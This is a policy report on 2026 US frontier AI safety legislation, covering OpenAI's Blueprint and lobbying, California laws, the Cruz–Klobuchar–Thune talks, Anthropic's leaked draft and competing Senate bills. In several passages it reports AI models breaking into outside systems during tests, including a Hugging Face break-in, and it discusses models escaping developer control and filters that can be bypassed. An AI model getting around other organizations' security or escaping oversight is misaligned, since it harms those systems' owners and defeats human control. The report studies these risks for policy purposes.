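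OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would cover a model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and would become compulsory once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and it would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

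The test would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a markup*. Eight days after the Blueprint, Anthropic published a competing plan for a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two plans, because it lets a developer release a model without permission but lets the commerce secretary suspend one in an emergency.

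OpenAI proposed two kinds of independent assessment. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check that they complied with the law and followed their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028. Developers above certain capability thresholds would also undergo periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. These assessors would examine the security of models, the company's internal monitoring and powerful models that it used only in-house, and would report to CAISI. OpenAI did not specify the thresholds or how often the technical assessments should take place. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned the need for a new private industry of assessors. It argued that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

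The main cybersecurity duty would require companies to protect unreleased model weights from theft by hackers or insiders. It would not prevent a company from publishing a model's weights.

The request on incident reporting was less complete. The Blueprint called for reports of "critical safety incidents" involving deployed models, including dangerous behavior and unauthorized access to sensitive weights, but suggested no deadline. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both allow 72 hours. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test, so a law limited to deployed models might not have covered it.

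In September Lehane went further, proposing that a company give prompt written notice when one of its models gets around another organization's security during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had already advocated this in California. He also supported federal reporting rules for other serious incidents, but wrote that OpenAI was still working out what they should cover. That could take a long time, since Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022 and the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

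For national preparedness, OpenAI asked the government to invest in biodefense, cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, and to tighten export controls on advanced chips. It wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. It also asked for legal certainty for developers that share safety information with one another. Some of these measures would help OpenAI commercially. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, and the rule for agencies would favor developers that already send their models to CAISI, as OpenAI does.

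The last request dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. CAISI would develop benchmarks for it, developers would share their measurements, and outside assessors would check them. The results would go to policymakers, but no result would require a developer to slow down. OpenAI was inconsistent about what it wanted to measure. In June it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems because AI was already accelerating AI development. In September Lehane wrote that such acceleration was evidence of where the technology was heading, but was not itself recursive self-improvement. Congress would have to choose a definition before CAISI could measure recursive self-improvement.

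The Blueprint also called for whistleblower protections, penalties for companies that break the rules, and liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. Lehane left these out of his list in September, although he cited the document as a whole. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, so OpenAI had asked for more on that point than the bill provides.

### What the post did not ask of Congress

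Lehane also wrote about state laws, OpenAI's internal safety practices and standards that companies could set together.

| Measure | How Lehane presented it |
|---|---|
| Testing, assessment, cybersecurity, incident reporting, preparedness and measures of self-improvement | Request to Congress |
| Common safeguards in state frontier laws | Request to the states until Congress acts |
| Alignment evaluation before a model's wider use inside the company | OpenAI's own practice for Astra |
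| Monitoring of everything a model does, including its written reasoning | OpenAI's own practice for Astra |
| Common standards for monitoring frontier models | Voluntary industry effort, to start without waiting for government |
| Written notice to organizations that a model breaks into | Legal duty that OpenAI had advocated in California |
| Agreed conditions for slowing or stopping development | Request to governments, with compatible international standards |

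Some press accounts blurred these differences. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the requests to Congress. Such a gate holds a model back until an evaluation has checked whether it behaves as its developer intended. Lehane described this kind of gate only as an internal rule at OpenAI. The federal test in the Blueprint would not be a gate, because CAISI could not stop a release and a late evaluation would not delay one.

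Stanciuc also listed monitoring for misalignment and written notice as federal requests. That reading is easier to defend because Lehane wrote that developers "should be required" to do both, but this was in a passage on industry standards, and he did not specify which government should impose the duty. Shah's shorter list of testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting included only requests Lehane had made of Congress.

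### A handful of companies and no named bill

Lehane wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. Start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier would be exempt. He called for "capability-based" regulation, with duties that depend on what a model can do, but gave no threshold. The House bills instead used computing power, revenue and spending, which are cruder measures of danger but which a company can calculate without first testing its model.

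He also opposed using frontier rules to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that most of them compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. His position would not necessarily exempt an open model that was among the most capable in the world. But he predicted that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier. If the rules follow the frontier as it advances, a model with capabilities that seem dangerous in 2026 could fall outside them a few years later.

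Lehane wrote that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised the safety bar, but he did not name a bill. This let the company work with the House sponsors and the senators at the same time. But lawmakers could not tell from the post whether OpenAI would accept provisions that went beyond the Blueprint, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

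### State laws as a model for Congress

OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism". States pass similar laws, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress later writes that standard into federal law. Lehane pointed to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which OpenAI supported, and to audit requirements in a pending Massachusetts bill. He also endorsed four more California bills. The legislature had already passed them, so the endorsements could influence only Governor Newsom's decision on whether to sign them.

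Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its system of independent verification organizations as voluntary, so developers do not have to use one. AB 1405's registry of AI auditors includes standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, places heavier duties on OpenAI itself. It covers companion chatbots and is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if their chatbots detect a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

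The fourth bill, AB 1864, became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). It regulates machines and services that make DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. Manufacturers must follow federal screening guidance to sell these machines in California, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). The duty falls on the companies that make DNA and the equipment for it, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described the bill as requiring AI models to follow the screening standards.

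All four endorsed bills were law within three weeks of the post. Only SB 1119 imposed substantial new duties on OpenAI, and none of the four required an outside assessment of its frontier models.

### How OpenAI's position had changed

OpenAI had been much less supportive of state regulation in early 2025. In a submission to the White House that March, it asked for relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane suggested at the time that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, could be the main point of contact. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 53 at first, as Stanciuc noted, but later pushed to make it stricter.

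By June 2026 the company wanted Congress to adopt the core of the state laws and then preempt them. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that it supported preempting state laws on the same frontier risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". States could still legislate on other matters, such as energy, education and the protection of young people. This was a better offer than the bare ban on state AI laws the Senate rejected in 2025, because it included federal duties.

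In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published on 15 July, Lehane still argued that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better. He also called the Great American AI Act draft a "productive step forward". Eight weeks later he endorsed SB 813 and its state-designated assessors. He wrote that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

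The Blueprint says explicitly that Congress should preempt state frontier laws. The September post did not mention preemption, though Lehane presented the Blueprint as the path to a federal framework. Someone who read only the post could have thought that OpenAI wanted a federal floor, especially as Lehane encouraged states to "raise the bar" until Congress acted.

OpenAI left the timing unclear. A framework could count as "in place" when the president signs the law, or only when CAISI has trained staff, working tests and certified assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress can preempt state laws quickly, but the federal system would take years to build. ARI had raised the same objection to the FRONTIER Act.

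### The charge of regulatory capture

A company that asks for regulation may be trying to shape it to its own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. Stanciuc raised this concern the morning after the request, arguing that OpenAI was asking for rules that a well-resourced laboratory like itself already met. Smaller rivals might struggle to afford compliance.

Good evidence supports the first half of the charge. OpenAI already sent models to CAISI for testing, had a safety framework and was subject to SB 53. It had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the same post, Lehane said the company had already strengthened the isolation of its research systems and widened its monitoring. Much of what he requested would have turned existing practice into law for OpenAI and its closest competitors. That could still improve safety, since a company can abandon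 a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, but it would have required little change from OpenAI at first.

The charge that the rules would shut out rivals is weaker. Lehane answered it in the post by limiting the rules to a handful of laboratories and exempting start-ups. He wrote that a federal framework should not weaken competition or entrench incumbents, and should reduce the concentration of power. He argued that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing risk, and that public standards with independent verification would replace those rules. Anthropic and Google could also afford an annual audit. The cost would matter most to a newcomer whose model was approaching the frontier, because it would have to pay for audits, assessments and security just as it began to compete with OpenAI. How much the cost mattered would depend on the threshold, which Lehane left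 open.

OpenAI stood to gain more from the limits on the government's power than from the cost to rivals. Under the Blueprint, it would keep the final decision on releasing a model and no longer have to follow separate state frontier laws. But it also asked for liability without a blanket exemption, which could be expensive after a serious accident. The Institute for Security and Technology said this liability was essential to give the other duties force, but noted that OpenAI had stated it only as a principle and left Congress to work out the legal standard.

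### Lobbying after the request

OpenAI's 9 September email to congressional offices was less detailed than the post. LaCasse, citing Punchbowl News, reported that it urged members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The company then supported several efforts without committing to one. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that by 14 September OpenAI was the most supportive party in the Senate Commerce Committee talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were more skeptical and feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

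On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. He had told the sponsors that the company could support the bill's system of independent verification organizations, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026). Both outlets presented this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The Blueprint had already asked Congress for such a requirement in June, so the new element was OpenAI's support for a provision in an actual bill.

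OpenAI endorsed three other federal bills in full that day: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. A company spokesperson confirmed the endorsements, which Politico first reported, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). The bills covered biological data and the threat of biological weapons, so they could not replace a general law on frontier safety.

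Lehane also joined Obernolte and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, on a panel at a wireless industry conference. When *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) covered the panel on 17 September, none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor, and the House was holding its last scheduled votes before the election. OpenAI signed the White House accord later that month, and political groups linked to its executives spent money on the midterm elections. As of 6 December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act as a whole or any other comprehensive frontier safety bill in Congress.

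## The Senate negotiation between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

The day after OpenAI's request, Semafor reported that Senators Ted Cruz (R-Texas), John Thune (R-South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) were drafting an AI safety bill and might introduce it the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other AI safety bill stood a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending congressional staff comments on a draft.

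The senators did not publish that draft. Outsiders know its terms only from Senate aides, lobbyists and other unnamed people, who described them to reporters while the negotiators were still changing them.

### What each senator could deliver

As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz could decide whether an AI bill got a markup. His committee also oversees the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Thune, as majority leader, controlled the Senate's floor time. Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks, and a bill needed Democratic support to reach 60 votes. Democrats otherwise had little influence over digital policy in 2026, as IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* noted, so the talks gave them a rare chance to shape a bill.

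Klobuchar could not speak for her whole party. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not one of the three negotiators and soon raised doubts publicly.

Cruz led the failed 2025 attempt to ban state AI regulation. Near the end, he agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then backed out, as Andrews recounted in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. At the time, Cruz wanted only "light-touch" federal rules, as did Thune, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025). But Thune had already worked with Klobuchar on an AI bill. By September 2026, he and Cruz were discussing binding duties for developers.

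Cruz had planned a committee markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In September he said the committee might still hold one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Reporters most often quoted his warning that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."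 *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026), published two days later, reported that the posts had an audience of 100 million people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon's warning was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although paddo points out that he also published a plan to keep building. These replies made it hard for lawmakers to dismiss Coxon as a lone disgruntled employee.

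The resignation probably gave the senators a reason to hurry with a bill they had already begun. LaCasse wrote that it largely motivated the Senate bill, but the timing makes that unlikely. Semafor published its report about a day and a half after Coxon's posts, and by then outside groups were already reviewing a draft. The resignation also followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems.

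### The mechanism as aides and lobbyists described it

The fullest descriptions came from two Reuters reports. The first, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), appeared on 11 September. According to two Senate aides, the bill would place a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. One aide said companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The bill would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have them. None of the reports gave a threshold in computing power, revenue or spending like those in the House bills.

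The second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), published on 14 September, described how the government might enforce the duty. A Senate aide and a lobbyist said the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

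The government might be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could then challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and it is unclear from the descriptions whether it would need a judge's approval before blocking a release.

The part of the bill about the courts would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One aide's examples included someone using an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons.

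KFGO, a local radio station, added on 19 September that developers would have to assess and report serious risks, and that the federal government could intervene if a company did not adequately address a safety concern (*Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill*, 2026). The senators had still not introduced a bill.

### A dangerous model under the draft

Suppose Halden, the invented company from the FRONTIER Act example, has finished a model and plans to release it on 1 May. In March, its testers find the model can help someone with basic laboratory training make a virus more dangerous. Halden now knows of a catastrophic risk, so the duty of care requires it to take reasonable steps. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter, which stops 98 of 100 test attempts.

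Halden reports the risk, and the commerce secretary asks for proof that its precautions are reasonable. The company sends its test results and argues that its competitors use similar filters. The secretary then sends auditors, who within a week find a way to word requests that regularly gets past the filter. Halden offers to fix the weakness but keeps its release date.

The negotiators had not settled whether the government could block a release by its own decision or would need a court order first. If the government can act alone, Halden has to hold the model back while it challenges the decision. If the government needs a court order, it has to persuade a judge before 1 May, or Halden may release the model while the case continues. A temporary order could block the release until the court rules, but no report said whether the draft provided for one. A delay in getting an order matters most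 for a model with downloadable weights, because no court can recall the copies.

In either case, the judge would have to decide whether a filter that stops 98 percent of attempts is reasonable. Halden would point to its competitors, and the government would point to the size of the possible harm. If the federal act covered the same risk, California could not use its frontier law to intervene in the meantime.

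Halden might also remain free to use the model internally, because the reported blocking power applied to releases. A power limited to releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover internal use.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate about the framework senators were drafting. ARI (2026) posted the letter on its website. Groups as different as Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies signed it, as did Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member.

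The signatories asked for mandatory, enforceable safety standards set by the government, arguing that companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to write their own rules. They also wanted compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models, including before a company uses one internally, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They called these safeguards the minimum they expected of any federal framework and suggested that Congress also consider whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots.

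The draft Reuters described met these demands only in part. It included a binding duty, but no report mentioned detailed government standards to support it. The secretary could send government auditors, who would be independent of the companies, but no report said the secretary had to. The draft's limits on state laws conflicted directly with the third demand.

### Who would decide that a model is unsafe

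The senators' disagreements became public within a day of the first report. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted difficult negotiations over how far the bill should go, and Stan identified the main dispute as who runs the safety tests.

Cantwell argued on X that "meaningful legislation" would send the most powerful models to scientists at the national laboratories, who would check whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories have long experience with weapons research and classified information. The case for using the Commerce Department instead is that CAISI already tests the main developers' models. Klobuchar said developers must work with "government experts" to verify and test their models, which could fit either arrangement.

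Commerce Department auditors would partly address the fear that the talks would let the industry police itself, but only if there were enough of them. Otherwise, the secretary would have to rely mostly on whatever proof the companies supplied.

The negotiators also had to divide power between the executive branch and the courts. Judicial review protects developers from officials who act on poor evidence or for political reasons, and the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June showed why a company might want that protection. But judges aren't experts in testing AI, and a lawsuit can take far longer than a product launch. A workable compromise would let the government impose a short suspension but require it to justify a longer one in court. No report showed that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had agreed on a compromise.

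### How strict the duty should be

A duty to take "reasonable" steps can adapt as models change, so Congress does not need to predict next year's models, and a developer cannot escape responsibility by complying with an outdated checklist. Companies might also prefer it to detailed rules that would force them all to use the same methods.

The weakness of the general duty is that nobody knows in advance what it requires. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so their common practice could become the test of reasonableness even if all of them were careless. The coalition wanted government-set standards to prevent this. Congress could keep the general duty and also tell the Commerce Department to define minimum precautions.

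The senators also described the bill's scope differently. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and Cantwell wanted tests for cyberattacks too. The coalition worried about models that escape human control. As Cruz described it, the law would not have covered the break-ins that had alarmed Congress that summer.

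Thune made the Republican argument for a narrow bill on 14 September, telling reporters that Congress could set guardrails for the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race. That is a fair reason to leave ordinary chatbots out of the bill, but a weaker one for leaving out cyberattacks, since both House texts treated a large enough attack as catastrophic.

### How far state laws would give way

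The reported override was much narrower than the ban Cruz had sought in 2025, because it applied only to certain risks and came with federal duties. Its supporters could argue that no state is well placed to judge whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, and that a developer should not face separate investigations of the same model. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had made the broader case in 2025, telling Axios that long-term AI development would require a consistent national policy.

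The coalition answered that Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Anthropic had taken a similar position in June 2026, when it urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic would therefore accept preemption if the federal law were rigorous enough, while the coalition wanted states to keep the power to pass stricter rules whatever the federal law contained.

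The scope of the federal duty also affected this dispute. If the bill covered only biological and nuclear threats, states could presumably keep enforcing their rules on cyberattacks and loss of control. But California, New York and Illinois each require one safety framework for all severe harms, so courts would have had to decide which parts of each law survived. A broader federal duty would have avoided that problem by displacing more state law.

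### From momentum to standstill

On 14 September President Trump said that existing authorities provided adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this as a signal that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had called for a federal law to preempt state rules, so the override might have appealed to him more than the duty of care.

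OpenAI's support for the talks helped Cruz and Thune, but it could make Democrats and safety groups more suspicious of the draft.

The senators had little time to settle any of this. Even if they had introduced a bill in the week of 14 September, the House would have had only days to consider it before leaving on the 17th. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) considered the chance to act before the midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a narrower proposal of his own, told them an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame-duck session too.

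On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Any markup would therefore have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him. He also objected that month to a separate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

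Republicans could have used their committee majority to approve a bill without Klobuchar, but it would have lacked the votes it needed on the Senate floor. The October recess was about to begin, so the committee's next realistic opportunity to approve a bill was after 9 November.

### Anthropic's objections and its own draft

Another account puts more of the responsibility for the delay on Anthropic. According to Newsquawk's undated summary, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, sources told Punchbowl News that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions, orders that would stop a company from acting.

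Cruz's account and Punchbowl's can both be true, because Democrats might have hesitated to support a safety bill that Anthropic, the laboratory most associated with calls for regulation, considered flawed. The disclosure demand would have made the bill stricter, while accepting the objection on injunctions would have weakened the government's enforcement powers.

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and showing a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked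 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| Question | Senate draft as reported in September | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Federal government, with its exact powers unsettled | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Who would examine models | Government auditors | Federally licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
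| Effect on state law | No state enforcement on certain severe risks | Override on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | Similar override, and no state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public but, as Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out, the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

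Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. He attributed the draft's limits on government to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. This motive is plausible, but in June Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release, and the October draft made this considerably harder. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

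The leak weakened Anthropic's position just as the Senate talks needed a compromise. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long known for promoting safety, as on the defensive. Critics of the Senate draft could no longer cite Anthropic as simply the company that wanted stricter rules. Cantwell had also released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, so the committee's top Republican and top Democrat were now working from different plans.

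### The talks after the election

As of 6 December 2026, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune appear not to have introduced a bill or published a text, and the Commerce Committee appears not to have held the lame-duck markup Cruz had mentioned.

After the election, Republicans had reason to hurry and Democrats had reason to wait, because Cantwell would probably replace Cruz as committee chair and decide whether to hold a markup in 2027. When a party takes control of the Senate, its senior member on a committee usually becomes the chair.

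## Competing Senate bills, inquiries and the blocked vote of 29 September

Other senators pushed their own proposals without waiting for Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. In September 2026 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, and Bernie Sanders proposed banning the most powerful AI systems outright. John Kennedy and Mark Warner each asked the Senate to act on a bill by unanimous consent, but a fellow Republican blocked Kennedy's request and Cruz blocked Warner's.

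### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program

Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems. The department oversees the national laboratories, where Cantwell also wanted the government to test models. Hawley's office presented the program as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The bill therefore covered more than the catastrophic risks in the House bills.

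Every developer of an advanced system would have to take part and hand over whatever the energy secretary needed to run the program. The secretary could ask for the system's code, its training data, its weights, and details of its design and training. A company would count as a developer once it took steps to start a training run, so these requests could come long before a model was finished.

A developer that refused could not sell the system, publish its weights or give anyone outside the company access to it. It would also be fined at least $1 million a day, even if it kept the system in-house, because the fine would apply to the refusal itself. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, a serious sum for Halden, the invented company in the earlier examples, which earned $8 billion over three years. A much richer company might pay the fine, but it still could not release its product.

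The Energy Department's testers would try to get around each system's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those they expected in the real world. They would then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by outside experts.

But the bill sets no standard that a system must meet. If the tests showed that Halden's new model could help someone make a virus more dangerous, the department would report the risk and could recommend ways to contain it. Halden could still release the model because it had cooperated. Blocking the release would require some other legal power.

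The sponsors designed the program mainly to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The program would also prepare options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

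Evidence from government tests would help Congress write better rules, especially since developers now supply most of what lawmakers know about unreleased models. But waiting for that evidence would delay the rules. If the bill had become law in late 2026, the secretary's plan could have arrived as late as the end of 2027, and Congress would then have had to pass another bill. The program could also make the government a target for spies if it held copies of several companies' weights. The bill provides for classified testing but has no specific rules for protecting those copies.

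### The campaign for a vote

The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no further action as of June 2026 and only one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members.

The sponsors cited the summer's break-ins in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wrote that the incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

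The incidents support that last point, because several happened during the companies' own tests. They are weaker evidence for this bill, because its ban on deployment, like the blocking power reported in Cruz's draft, does not cover a company's internal tests. The ban would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though the program might have helped if government testers had seen the models first and warned OpenAI about what they could do.

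Congressional leaders and the president showed little interest in a vote. On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the next day Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. Thune was working on a different bill.

Hawley continued to argue for compulsory testing, writing in the Washington Post on 29 September that models should undergo national security tests before deployment, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also planned a separate bill on AI companies' legal liability. As of 6 December 2026, the Senate appears not to have voted on S. 2938.

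### Kennedy's kill switch

On 16 September, Kennedy tried a faster route by asking for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy worried that a model able to improve itself might escape human control, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

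Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, which might reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyzes prescriptions. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

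A narrower definition could have answered much of Paul's objection. The House bills, for example, used thresholds that would exclude most medical software. A harder problem for Kennedy was that a company under commercial pressure might hesitate to shut down its own product. And once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer may have no way to shut it down.

### Sanders's proposed ban

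Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted to prevent superintelligence from being developed, so that no one would need a kill switch. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

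A person who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders's office compared the prison terms with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

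The office defended the pause by citing the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic had promised to pause or delay new models in similar circumstances. These promises are weak because each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Sanders's bill would take that decision from them, but it would also stop development at companies whose safeguards were working.

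*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, set out two tests for superintelligence. The first covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. On a broad reading, the first test could have banned a product already on sale.

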